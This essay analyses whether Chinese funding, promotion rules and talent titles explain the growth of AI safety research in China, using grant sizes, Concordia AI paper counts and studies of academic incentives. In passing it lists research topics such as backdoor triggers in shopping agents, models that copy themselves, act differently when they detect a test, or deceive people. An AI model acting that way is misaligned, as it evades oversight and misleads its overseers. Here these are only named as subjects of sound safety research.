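The 500,000-yuan alignment grants look small next to most other awards. An NSFC life science programme of the same type, which opened a few months earlier, offered ten projects about 2 million yuan each. NSFC's 2026 joint fund with companies pays about 2.6 million yuan for a key project and 10 million for an integrated one. In 2025 its information science department planned six major projects of up to 15 million yuan each. Jiangsu's basic research plan for 2026, which encourages AI-driven science, allows up to 5 million yuan for a key project. Even a doctoral student can get 300,000 yuan from NSFC, under a scheme described in *关于开展2023年度国家自然科学基金青年学生基础研究项目（博士研究生）推荐工作的通知*.

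| Grant | Yuan per project | Compared with an alignment grant |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, 2023 | 300,000 | 0.6 times |
| **Generative AI, including alignment, 2023** | **500,000** | **1** |
| Life science programme, 2023 | about 2 million | 4 times |
| Joint fund with companies, key project, 2026 | about 2.6 million | 5 times |
| Jiangsu basic research, key project, 2026 | up to 5 million | 10 times |
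| Joint fund with companies, integrated project, 2026 | about 10 million | 20 times |
| Information science major project, 2025 | up to 15 million | 30 times |

The table exaggerates the gap in annual funding, because the alignment grants lasted only a year. The life science grants ran for three years and the joint fund's for four, so a key project in either gets about 650,000 to 670,000 yuan a year. The alignment grants were about a quarter smaller per year. The larger differences are that NSFC funded few alignment projects and funded them only briefly.

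NSFC also paid the same for alignment as for the other subjects in the programme, such as faster training. If each research direction had one winner, a third of the programme's money went to alignment and evaluation, a far larger share than safety gets in any other call described here.

AI for science is a clearer priority. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, examined another NSFC call that supports generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. According to the University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), the sums for each project were also relatively modest, but the call is part of a systematic effort to spread AI across the sciences. Safety has no comparable effort, so a machine learning professor seeking funding in 2026 would have better prospects building an AI agent for chemists than studying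 whether that agent was honest.

Joint funding with companies could matter more for the adoption of safety tools than the size of any grant. NSFC and the companies both pay into a joint fund, and the topics come from industry's urgent needs. Jiangsu says that in its version, the company sets the problem, pays for the work and judges the result. A safety tool from such a project would have a likely user from the start. But companies would have to ask for one, and the first topic in the joint fund's 2026 guide is a polymer project for China National Petroleum Corporation.

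### What has changed since early 2024

Governments have done more to set up safety institutions than to offer safety grants. In 2023, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu issued measures to promote large models or artificial general intelligence. Some of these encouraged alignment research, and Beijing's called for safety benchmarks. In 2024, Shanghai and Beijing each set up an AI safety and governance lab, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. At the end of that year there was still no news of the Shanghai lab's work.

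In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presents as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little public information about it existed despite its potential importance. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. The concerns behind the project include data leaks and hallucinations.

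An institution can support academics without issuing a grant call, by paying salaries, sharing computing power or asking a professor to help write a test. Concordia AI's 2024 finding is therefore out of date as a description of state interest. It is more accurate as a description of grants, because few calls name safety even now, and most of those that do give it a minor place.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points to a lack of figures for funding targeted at AI safety. It cites an estimate that scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in charitable donations in 2023, but nobody has separated out how much, if any, went to AI safety. The article also reports an argument that China's funding structure and rules for nonprofits favour work inside established institutions. If so, someone who wants a career in safety has more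 reason to stay at a university and accept how it judges researchers.

### Who wins NSFC grants

Even small grants matter to a career, since many institutions won't give tenure without one. *Mapping China's Scientific Workforce* (Ningjie Liu, Dongbo Shi and Jiyu Zhang, 2026), summarised by SCCEI, examines who gets grants, using all 746,732 projects that NSFC funded from 1986 to 2023. Many Chinese scientists share a name, so the researchers trained a statistical model to tell them apart by institution, field, grant size and the wording of project titles. The model identified 405,318 scientists from 277,161 names, with 97.9% accuracy.

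Access to grants has widened over the four decades. The share going to the C9, the nine most prestigious universities, fell from 22% to 12%, while the share going to universities outside the elite programmes rose from 8% to 35%. Most of that gain was in the smallest grant categories. About 40 elite universities still receive about half of Key Program funding, and Key Program awards are about seven times as large as the average individual grant. Scientists who do change institutions move from elite to non-elite universities more often than the reverse.

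The main safety groups are at universities at the top of this hierarchy. Of the 11 groups that Concordia AI identified in 2024, at least seven were at Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, all members of the C9. Professors at these universities have good access to large grants whatever they study. If safety researchers turned out to be better funded than other computer scientists, that might be due more to their universities than to their subject.

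Competition for a first grant has also become tougher. Between 2011 and 2022, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose by 78%, while the number of researchers winning their first NSFC grant rose by only 32%. By 2022 there were 2.4 new doctorates for every new grant holder. *2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请、评审与资助工作综述* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that NSFC received 316,982 applications in 2023, 3.3% more than the year before.

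The General Program approved about 12% of applications in 2025. Suppose a researcher with six years to earn tenure could apply every year, with the same 12% chance each time. The chance of winning at least once is

1 − 0.88⁶ ≈ 54%.

If switching to a favoured subject raised the yearly chance to 15%, this would rise to 62%. That increase of eight percentage points could change someone's plans when their job depends on winning a grant. It is unknown whether safety proposals have such an advantage, because NSFC's published approval rates group them with the rest of computer science. This calculation also simplifies real careers, since young researchers normally start with a grant meant for beginners.

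Those grants became easier to get in 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026) reports that NSFC said in August it would fund over 69,560 projects that year, 31% more than in 2025. Its main programme for young researchers grew by half, adding 12,046 projects, which implies a total of about 36,000. Applications grew more slowly. Young safety researchers will presumably win some of the extra grants and acknowledge NSFC in their papers, but so will young researchers in every other science. A later rise in NSFC-funded safety papers would therefore not show that NSFC had begun to favour safety.

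### The ladder of talent titles

NSFC has three levels of awards for young scientists. *关于2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* lists them, from lowest to highest, as the Youth, Excellent Young and Distinguished Young funds. The notice for 2026 lists them as Categories C, B and A of a single youth fund. Category C is a three-year starter grant, often a researcher's first. Categories B and A are talent titles, or "hats", that universities advertise and compete for.

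The new names sound less like honours, which fits the campaign against judging people by their titles. But universities can still recruit by title, for example by advertising for a "Category A winner" instead of a "Distinguished Young Scholar".

Grants in all three categories are lump sums, so applicants in 2026 did not have to submit a budget. This flexibility is valuable in safety research because models often go out of date, and a winner can then move money from computing to staff. Postdocs can apply for Category C, according to Peking University's checklist for applicants, so it is open to some people the generative AI programme excluded.

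The youth awards have upper age limits, which put pressure on researchers to produce results early. In 2026, NSFC added a separate review in Category A for men under 35 and women under 38, with long-term support for the winners. Candidates could apply before they had a job in China if they had signed a contract or letter of intent and would start by the end of November. A man who began a four-year safety project at 33 would be too old for this review by the time he had results, but he might be able to publish several conference papers in time.

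NSFC does not reserve these awards for particular subjects. Its criteria for the doctoral grant, one level below Category C, suggest what it looks for early in a research career. Universities nominate students who have a strong interest in basic research, can propose a clear and original direction of their own, and can design the work independently. NSFC's reviewers then choose among the nominees. A student with a new theory of why models deceive people could do well under these criteria, while one who made an existing filter cheap enough for every company to run might find it harder to prove originality, as at NeurIPS.

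CAST also awards a title, through its Young Elite Scientists Sponsorship Program. If CAST's refusal to count NeurIPS 2026 papers extends to this programme, a young alignment researcher whose best paper of the year was at NeurIPS would have to put forward other work.

### One alignment researcher's rise

Yang Yaodong of Peking University is an example of how far a researcher can advance while working on alignment. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, a page that presents Yang's team to companies, lists Yang's CAST title, selection for a national programme for high-level young talent, selection for a scheme that funds Chinese scholars returning from abroad, and the university's Boya fellowship. It also lists over a hundred papers and more than 30 million yuan in project funding from NSFC, the science ministry, city science commissions and laboratories run jointly with companies.

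Alignment may have played a part in Yang's success, but that sum is 60 times the 500,000-yuan grant offered in the generative AI programme, the first call to mention alignment.

Yang's career shows that alignment researchers can advance in Chinese universities. The team's work includes BeaverTails, a dataset for safety training, and Safe RLHF, a method that trains a model to be helpful while limiting harm. Yang has also won titles, supervised doctoral students and run a centre on AI safety and governance.

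This does not show that alignment caused Yang's success. Yang also works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and on systems of several agents. Yang won prizes at a robot learning conference in 2020 and a conference on agents in 2021, before ChatGPT made alignment fashionable. Earlier posts and degrees in London would have helped with a scheme for returning scholars in any field. Success may also have made the alignment work possible, since a researcher who already has titles and several grants can risk working on a subject that might bring no reward.

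Yang's career is also well known because it went well. University websites don't profile people who turned to alignment, missed their targets and left after six years. A fairer test would take all Category B applicants from the same year, match safety researchers with others of the same age and publication record, and compare how many in each group won. NSFC has the applications, including rejected ones.

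## What publication counts show

Unlike one researcher's rise, counts of papers can show whether Chinese academics as a group have moved towards safety, as long as the counting rules stay the same. Concordia AI has kept a count since April 2023.

### From six papers a month to 57

| Period | Frontier AI safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | about 6 |
| Half-year before May 2024 | nearly 15 |
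| 2024 as a whole | about 18 |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The first two figures come from *The State of AI Safety in China* and the third from Concordia AI's review of 2024. The last two come from its July 2026 report, as covered by EconoTimes.

The April 2026 count was probably not a fluke, although monthly counts vary by chance and with conference deadlines. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gives 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, based on Concordia AI's online database. The episode also describes a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023, but Concordia AI's own average for that year was about seven, so the rise was closer to eightfold.

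The number of papers published each month held steady through 2024, and Concordia AI suggested that interest had levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT. The monthly count then doubled by June 2025. Papers funded by the state's first alignment grants could have appeared at about that time, but each of the six projects would have had to produce 36 papers a year to account for the increase.

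Concordia AI had expected faster growth if advances in AI agents, robots or AI for science gave researchers new things to study. Agents were already a popular topic in 2024, when 17 papers, or about 8% of the year's total, had "agent" in their titles. New topics could explain faster growth without any change in how universities reward papers.

### What Concordia AI includes

Concordia AI counts papers to which Chinese authors made a substantial contribution, including preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. A preprint may never be accepted at a conference, and then it gets no credit under the CCF list. The counts therefore measure what researchers write and only indirectly reflect what universities reward.

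The December 2024 figures come from an updated version of the database used in May. EconoTimes does not give the rules behind the 2026 figures, so the earliest and latest figures in the series may not be fully comparable.

The count could also drift even if the wording of the rules stayed the same, because the meaning of "frontier" changes as models improve. In May 2024, Concordia AI gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models and GPT-3 as an example of a model that fell short. By 2026, researchers could run models better than GPT-3.5 on a single good graphics card. If Concordia AI kept the threshold at GPT-3.5, almost any new safety paper on a language model would now qualify, and the count would exaggerate the growth. If it raised the threshold as models improved, it would exclude much of the work that a small university group can afford to do, and the count would understate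 the growth.

### Who writes the papers

Concordia AI calls a research group "key" if at least one of its members was among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. It listed 13 groups in October 2023, under a looser rule. In May 2024 it removed five for lack of recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, for a total of 11. By December the list had 24 groups. The July 2026 report identified 28, including 20 at universities, according to EconoTimes.

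Total output was steady, so Concordia AI thought the jump from 11 to 24 could mean that more researchers were making safety their main subject. A simpler explanation is that the database had grown. At the monthly rates above, it held about 130 papers in May 2024 and 270 in December. If Concordia AI counted every paper since April 2023, a professor who supervised one safety paper every six months would have had two by May and three by December, and their group would have become "key" without any change in its work.

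The later figures are harder to explain this way. Between the end of 2024 and July 2026, the list gained only four groups, while monthly output roughly tripled. Concordia AI may have tightened its criteria for listing groups again, or the established groups may have become much more productive. Most of the new papers may also have come from people who had written only one or two on safety. That would fit the topic claim best, because researchers following rewards would probably try a popular subject and move on when it was no longer rewarded. Anyone with the database could check this by counting how many authors appear in it only once.

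Universities account for 71% of the key groups. Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a university, co-authored about one paper in ten, or roughly six a month at the April 2026 rate. The number of company labs on the list rose from two to five between May and December 2024, while the number of other groups rose from nine to 19. Company researchers don't face up-or-out contracts, so growth among them must have another cause, although they often write papers with university students and professors.

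The high university share is weak evidence about incentives, because it is typical of Chinese AI research in general. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that universities and public institutes are the main contributors to AI research in China, while companies take part more widely in the United States. The Cognitive Revolution adds that China has no equivalent of the American nonprofits that built much of the Western safety field. Chinese researchers who want to work on safety therefore have few options outside universities and public institutes.

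### What the papers are about

Concordia AI sorts the papers by research direction. These are the main ones, with examples from *The State of AI Safety in China*:

| Direction | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do | Fudan University's method for teaching agents social norms |
| Robustness | Withstanding attacks and other disturbances | Hidden triggers in shopping agents, from Peking University and WeChat AI |
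| Systemic safety | Wider risks, such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse | A red-teaming benchmark for chemistry |
| Evaluation | Detecting dangerous abilities | Tianjin University's tests for power-seeking |
| Interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | Peking University's work on reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity |

Alignment was the largest research direction in May 2024, and alignment and robustness dominated the year as a whole. Interpretability was a small part of the total, though its paper count and share both grew during the year.

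*The State of AI Safety in China* attributes the shortage of interpretability papers to the exclusion of small models from the count, since much interpretability research uses them. The count would include a student's two-month project on jailbreaks for GPT-4 but not a two-year project on how a small model represents lies. The shortage therefore may not be due to academic incentives, even though understanding a model's internals can take longer than attacking it.

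The topic totals can't test the method claim either, because one category can include both attacks that companies wouldn't use and defences they need. The four robustness papers that Concordia AI highlighted in May 2024 were all about attacks, but it picked them as notable examples, so they may not be typical. Its review of 2024 also mentions papers on defences against malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards, and on making models forget dangerous knowledge so that jailbreaks have less to extract.

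A better breakdown would label each paper as an attack, a benchmark, a defence or a usable tool. At Concordia AI's monthly rates, its database would have held roughly 1,000 papers by mid-2026, and labelling them all at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours. The labels would show whether attacks and benchmarks had grown faster than defences, which is close to what the method claim predicts.

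A breakdown by venue would be just as useful, but the totals mix preprints with accepted papers. If venue rules were driving the growth, it should be strongest in papers aimed at class A and B venues. Researchers get little credit under the rules for workshop papers or for preprints they never submit anywhere, so a similar rise in those would suggest that they had other motives.

### From growth to share

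From nearly 15 papers a month to 57 is a 3.8-fold rise, but part of it reflects the growth of Chinese AI research as a whole. The change in safety's share of Chinese AI papers is

3.8 ÷ g,

where g is the growth in all Chinese AI papers over the same period.

| Growth in all Chinese AI papers (g) | Change in safety's share |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
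| 3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3.8-fold | none |

No good published figure for g covers exactly these months, but conference data allow a rough estimate. NeurIPS submissions grew by an average of 18% a year between 2020 and 2025. The share of top AI researchers who work in China grew by about 15% a year between 2022 and 2025, according to Carnegie China. If these two rates are combined, Chinese AI papers grew by about 35% a year. The middle of the half-year before May 2024 is about 2.2 years before April 2026, so g would be about 1.9 or 2, and safety's share would have nearly doubled.

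This estimate could be far off because it uses submissions from all countries and counts researchers instead of papers, and because growth may have been faster than average in the last two years. The rise in safety papers is also smaller, 3.2-fold instead of 3.8-fold, when measured from the 2024 average of 18 papers a month. Safety's share of Chinese AI research still very probably rose, because Chinese AI papers would have had to grow by about 83% a year, more than twice the estimated rate, for that share to stay the same.

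Comparing safety papers with all AI papers may be misleading, because Concordia AI mainly counts work on large models, and AI researchers everywhere have been moving to large models from other subjects. Suppose a country publishes 1,000 AI papers, of which 200 are about large models and ten of those are about safety. Later it publishes 2,000, of which 760 are about large models and 38 of those are about safety. Safety has gone from 1% to 1.9% of AI papers, but it is still 5% of papers on large models. The increase comes from researchers moving to large models, while the interest in safety among those working on them has stayed the same.

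Promotion rules might have encouraged that move, because large models are popular with reviewers, but we couldn't infer from it whether the rules favoured safety. The best denominator would be the number of Chinese papers on large models each month, counted under the same authorship and preprint rules. If that number also grew 3.8-fold, there would be no shift towards safety to explain.

### Crowding into popular topics

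Chinese researchers may respond more strongly than others when a subject becomes fashionable. The Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University analysed the topics, citations, authors and collaborating institutions of 118,000 papers published between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In their AI frontier index for the first quarter of 2026, which Caixin reported on, mainland China's research was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range.

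A common measure of concentration is the share of a country's papers that are on the ten most popular topics. That share depends on how the compilers define topics. If they treat "agents" as a single topic, it may be near the top of the list, but if they divide it into shopping agents, coding agents, agent safety and so on, the parts may all fall outside the top ten. A ranking of countries also doesn't show how far apart they are.

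The result fits the idea that Chinese academics choose topics where papers are easiest to publish, but it doesn't show that promotion rules are the reason. A doctoral student hoping for a job at Tencent would also choose a popular topic, and so would a professor who thinks agents are the most important development in AI.

It is also unclear whether safety is one of the popular topics. Caixin's list includes reasoning, reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, agents, and evaluation, and some safety papers would fall under the last two. But at Concordia AI's rates, Chinese researchers wrote only about 600 frontier safety papers over those five quarters. If they wrote between a quarter and a half of the 118,000 papers in the index, safety made up 1% to 2% of their work. This figure is rough because the two sources don't cover the same set of papers.

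Safety's share can be larger at a leading institute. The *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026) covers research at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences in the first half of 2026. It has 32 pages on AI, of which three are on AI safety (or security), compared with 13 each on large models and robotics.

### How China compares with the United States

If safety research had grown equally fast in every country, Chinese promotion rules would be an unlikely cause of its growth in China. Stanford University's AI Index, which counts only accepted papers, provides the best comparison between countries, though it covers the broader category of "responsible AI", which includes bias and governance as well as alignment and interpretability.

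In 2024 the United States had 788 such papers and China had 322. In 2025 China overtook the United States, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. If the American total had stayed the same, China's would have had to rise at least 2.4-fold in one year. The United States still has more papers in total for 2019 to 2025.

The AI Index notes that the reversal fits China's general lead in AI publications, while CIW sees a "structural shift in research focus". They disagree about whether safety's share of Chinese AI research has changed. China's general lead can't fully explain the reversal, because China already published more AI papers than the United States in 2024, when it was far behind in responsible AI. Its growing presence at top conferences would explain some of the change, but growth of about 35% a year is much less than 2.4-fold. Unless the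 American total fell sharply, Chinese researchers probably did turn towards these subjects in 2025.

Chinese academics started from a low base. In the 2024 counts, China had about two-fifths as many responsible AI papers as the United States. Because China published more AI papers overall, the gap in responsible AI's share of papers was probably wider, though a fair comparison would use only papers at the same conferences. Chinese academics had been under strong pressure to publish for years, yet they were less likely than Americans to choose these subjects. The pressure therefore can't by itself explain why they started to catch up in 2025, but it may have made them switch faster once the subjects became attractive for other reasons.

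The papers' topics also point to causes that the two countries share. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution matched recent Chinese papers with Western work on the same problems, including models that copy themselves to other computers, models that behave differently when they detect a test, and AI deception. These are selected examples, so they don't show how similar the two fields are overall. But a group in Shanghai that reads the same papers as one in London may choose a similar topic whatever its university's promotion rules are.

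The podcast's host also asked chatbots how many safety papers the United States or the English-speaking world produces each month and got an estimate of 50 to a few hundred. That range is too wide to show whether China is level or several times behind.

Even careful comparisons between countries depend on how papers are assigned to them. International collaborations accounted for 29.9% in the index that Caixin covered. If a student at Tsinghua writes a jailbreak paper with a professor at Stanford, the paper might count for both countries in one database and only for the first author's country in another. Under the first method, growth in collaboration could raise both national totals without anyone writing more papers.

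### Comparing universities before and after a rule change

The ranking from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which has a field for ethics and safety, could provide a convincing test of the topic claim. If some universities adopted the ranking for promotion decisions while similar universities kept only the CCF list, researchers could compare safety's share of AI papers in both groups before and after the change.

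Here is an invented example:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities that adopt the ranking | 2.0% | 4.0% | +2.0 points |
| Universities that do not | 2.0% | 3.4% | +1.4 points |

Safety's share doubles at the universities that adopt the ranking, rising by 2.0 percentage points. It rises by 1.4 points at the other universities, so the estimated effect of the ranking is the difference, 0.6 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a new chatbot or a national regulation.

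The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. That would be wrong if universities adopted the ranking because they had just hired several safety professors. The study should include several years before the rule to check whether the groups were already changing at the same rate. It should also follow individual researchers, because a university can raise its safety share by hiring, even if nobody already there changes topic. And it would have to cover several years after the rule, since a researcher who changes topic in response may take a year or more to publish.

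Comparing publication counts across universities can easily mislead, and Tsinghua's new AI safety hub is an example. The hub opened in July 2026 and plans to send students to safety centres abroad. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the organisers said its money came from neither the government nor the university. If Tsinghua publishes more safety papers over the next two years, the hub may be part of the reason. But Tsinghua already had leading safety groups, which may be why the hub opened there, and its output might have grown faster than other universities' even without the hub.

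The comparison would also need about 24,000 AI papers from each group in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6-point effect in the example. If a typical university published 500 a year, each group would need 24 universities, with two years of papers from before the change and two from after it. About 2,700 of the papers would be on safety, more than twice as many as Concordia AI's database probably held in mid-2026. A broader definition of safety would help, and an effect of two percentage points would require only about a tenth as many papers.

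The same design could test the method claim by measuring the mix of attacks, benchmarks, defences and usable tools among safety papers from universities that have abandoned up-or-out contracts. If pressure to publish quickly had been holding back slower work, defences and tools should become more common at these universities after the change than at universities that kept the contracts.

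## How Chinese academics respond to rewards

Several studies have measured how Chinese academics react when a bonus, contract or talent title changes their incentives. None is about AI safety, but they can help predict what happens there. Academics may write more papers, write better or worse ones, or change subject. The topic claim is about changing subject, which researchers have studied least.

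### Cash bonuses

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) examined submissions to the journal *Science* from 2000 to 2009. It compared the effects of cash bonuses for individuals, which were common in China, Korea and Turkey, with those of other incentives, such as Britain's practice of tying department funding to publications. Bonuses raised the number of submissions but had no effect on publication success, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011).

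Suppose a country's researchers submit 100 papers a year and get eight accepted. If a bonus leads them to submit 140 and they still get eight accepted, they have gained nothing and reviewers have 40 more papers to read.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only one very selective journal. Bonuses might well get more papers into ordinary journals, where most academics earned their bonuses. Countries that introduced bonuses may have changed their universities in other ways at the same time.

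If AI researchers respond the same way, a reward for conference papers would increase the number of drafts more than the number of accepted papers. Concordia AI counts preprints, so its total would include the extra drafts.

### Contracts and the quality of papers

A survey of 1,099 academics at 21 Chinese research universities, published in *Studies in Higher Education* (2024), estimated the effect of the tenure track with a quasi-experimental method, which tries to imitate a randomised trial without random assignment. The tenure track increased the number of papers academics published but reduced the number of high-quality ones. Academics published more partly because they collaborated more with other institutions.

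This is the most direct evidence that up-or-out contracts distort research in China. But universities usually apply these contracts only to new staff, so people on the tenure track tend to be younger and earlier in their careers than their colleagues. Statistical adjustments may not fully account for these differences.

*Promotion and Academic Production in Chinese Universities* concludes that high-quality papers come mainly when promotion pressure eases, as we would expect if that pressure lowers quality. The economists in its sample don't fit this pattern well. They published about as many papers at every rank, and low-quality work still made up nearly 70% of the output of full professors, who had the least to gain from it. Perhaps the habit of writing quick papers is hard to break after years of practice, or universities had promoted the people who liked writing them. Full professors also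 have students who need papers, which may also contribute.

Studies outside China find a clearer change after tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that output rises sharply on the tenure track and peaks just before tenure. Output then usually stays high in laboratory subjects such as chemistry and falls substantially in subjects such as mathematics. To separate the effect of tenure from that of age, the study compared people at the same career age who had received tenure in different years, and the change in output followed the year of tenure.

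After tenure, researchers also did more novel and risky work but wrote fewer highly cited papers, so whether their research improved depends on the measure of quality. A tenured professor who stops studying jailbreaks to work on an untested theory of why models deceive people might score higher on novelty but lower on citations. Professors at Tongji University, where tenured staff now face repeated assessments, may never feel secure enough to make that choice.

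### Talent titles

The best-known study of a Chinese talent title is Shi, Liu and Wang's 2023 paper on Young Thousand Talents, a state programme that recruits young scientists from abroad. Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* gives the study's sample as 399 people from the first four cohorts, while Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* gives 339. The researchers matched each recruit with a scientist who had a similar education and early record but stayed in academia abroad.

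After returning, the recruits published 27% more papers than the researchers they were matched with, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They published 144% more papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory.

That second figure partly reflects the recruits gaining their own laboratories. Only 14% of them had held faculty posts abroad, compared with 89% of the 73 people who turned the programme down. In China, many recruits could hire their own students and choose their own projects. Once the researchers adjusted for funding and team size, the ratio of the recruits' last-authored papers to their matches' fell from 2.4 to 1.4.

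A title can therefore increase output by giving people money and students, without changing what they want. But the recruits also changed country, so the comparison can't isolate the title's effect.

Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022) studied the same programme in *Bootstrapping Science?* and found no net effect on recruits' productivity over six years. The recruits' output dropped at first, then recovered enough to make up the loss. This was a preliminary draft, but it also used matched comparisons, so the estimated benefit probably depends a good deal on how researchers choose matches and measure output.

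*Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the title by comparing title-holders both with scientists who returned to China without one and with scientists who never moved. The groups performed similarly in the first years, while the newcomers were recruiting students and buying equipment, and then the title-holders pulled ahead over five or six years. Selection could exaggerate the title's effect, because committees give titles to people they expect to do well. But many universities offered generous packages of their own to returnees without a state title, which would make the title look less valuable than it was.

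These studies measure how much people published and where, or how often others cited their work. They don't show whether a title led anyone to change their research subject.

### After the 2020 reforms

In February 2020, the government ordered institutions to stop paying for papers and not to hire or promote people solely on their number of papers or citations, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). Two years later, academics who had studied the reform said China had done little to advance its goals, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’* (2022). Zou (2024), in *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate*, described reports that, more than four years after the order, two professors' teams had each received 1 million yuan for papers in *Nature*.

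Two awards don't show how common such payments still are. The effect of the reforms on research is also hard to measure, because the order applied to the whole country at once, the pandemic was disrupting laboratories in the same months, and ChatGPT appeared less than three years later.

AI researchers could be a useful comparison group. The order was aimed at papers in the Science Citation Index, which matter a lot to chemists and much less to people who publish at NeurIPS. If it had worked, chemists' publishing habits should have changed more than those of machine learning researchers at the same universities. For the same reason, the reform probably did little to encourage or discourage conference papers on AI safety.

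### Whose topics academics follow

The closest Chinese study of topic choice, *Power and the Direction of Research* (Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou, 2022), examines what happened to academics' research when their department got a new head. It covers the publications of 42,395 social scientists at 109 leading universities from 1990 to 2019.

They measured changes of topic from the abstracts of papers:

1. They gave each word in an abstract a weight, which was higher if the word appeared often there and rarely in other abstracts.
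2. They scored the similarity of two papers by multiplying the weights of each word the papers shared and adding up the results.
3. For each academic in each year, they compared that year's papers with everything the head had published so far and kept the highest score.
4. They followed this score from three years before the head took office to four years after.

The score rose immediately after the appointment, with no rise beforehand, and stayed higher for at least four years. The number of papers that staff wrote did not change, so a study that counted only papers would have missed the effect.

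Acemoglu and colleagues describe the increase in similarity both as a rise of about 7% and as 81% of the similarity between two randomly chosen colleagues who had never written together. Because the score records only the closest pair of papers, an academic could raise it with one article on the head's favourite subject, without changing the rest of their work.

The rise could also simply come from colleagues adding new deans to their papers. *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia* finds that becoming dean of an economics school adds 0.7 articles a year to a person's output. The extra articles are written with colleagues at the same university and are more likely to be on topics outside the dean's earlier field. If a labour economist adds the new dean's name to a paper on wages, a score based on all their papers would jump because they now share one, even though only the dean has changed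 topic.

Joint papers would not easily explain Acemoglu and colleagues' other results. New heads in the same discipline at other universities had no effect, although their appointments might also have signalled which subjects were in favour. For Communist Party secretaries with academic records, the effect was about three times as large as for ordinary heads, though the estimate is noisy. At Peking University, the effect was stronger for staff hired after the tenure track began. That fits the idea that academics shift their research towards that of whoever can end their contract, but the result covers 20 departments at one university.

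In Singapore, whose universities follow British and American models, 58 changes of leadership in 17 departments had no detectable effect on topics.

Public honours did not draw academics towards the winner's subjects either. About three years after the education ministry named someone a Cheung Kong Scholar, one of China's highest academic titles, colleagues in the same discipline had, if anything, moved away from that person's subjects. This evidence suggests that the titles won by an alignment researcher such as Yang Yaodong would draw fewer academics into alignment than appointing an alignment researcher as dean.

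Heads with weaker publication records had the most influence on their staff's research topics, while those with strong records had almost none. Citations fell when a less productive head replaced a more productive one and rose when the reverse happened. Both changes came entirely from the papers most similar to the new head's work.

The effect would probably be smaller in computer science. It was smallest in the top tenth of departments, and the main safety groups are at universities of that rank. It also tended to be weaker in disciplines whose members agree more about theories and methods, as natural scientists generally do, though chance could explain that pattern (p = 0.097). Computer scientists are also partly protected because anonymous reviewers abroad decide whether NeurIPS accepts their papers. A department head would find it harder to dismiss someone with five class A papers on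 an unwelcome subject than someone whose work only the department had judged.

### The price of a new subject

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get biomedical scientists in the United States to change subject, which Acemoglu and colleagues could not do because they did not study grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own subjects, but it also issues targeted calls, which reserve money for a particular purpose. Scientists' decisions about whether to apply to these calls show how far they will move from their usual subject for money.

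Myers first needed a measure of distance, and used an algorithm that scores how closely two documents are related. The weight of topic j in document x is

w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j)),

where λ rises with the number of times the topic appears in the document and f is how common the topic is across all documents. To compare documents a and b, the algorithm multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the products:

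Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b).

Two documents get far more points for sharing a rare subject than for sharing a common one. For example, suppose "vaccine" appears in one document in 100, "Zika" appears in one in 10,000, and λ is 1 in every case. Two documents that both mention vaccines get 10 × 10 = 100 points for it, and two that both mention Zika get 100 × 100 = 10,000.

Myers then compared each call's objectives with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. A statistical model estimated how much similarity and money each affected the decision to apply, allowing for the number of competitors a scientist could expect. Finally, Myers calculated how much extra money would make a less familiar project as attractive as a more familiar one.

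A move of one standard deviation required about four times as much money. The working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is not a large change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV in them would be an average one. The scientist would need roughly four times the funding to find the HIV-related project as attractive as the dengue project.

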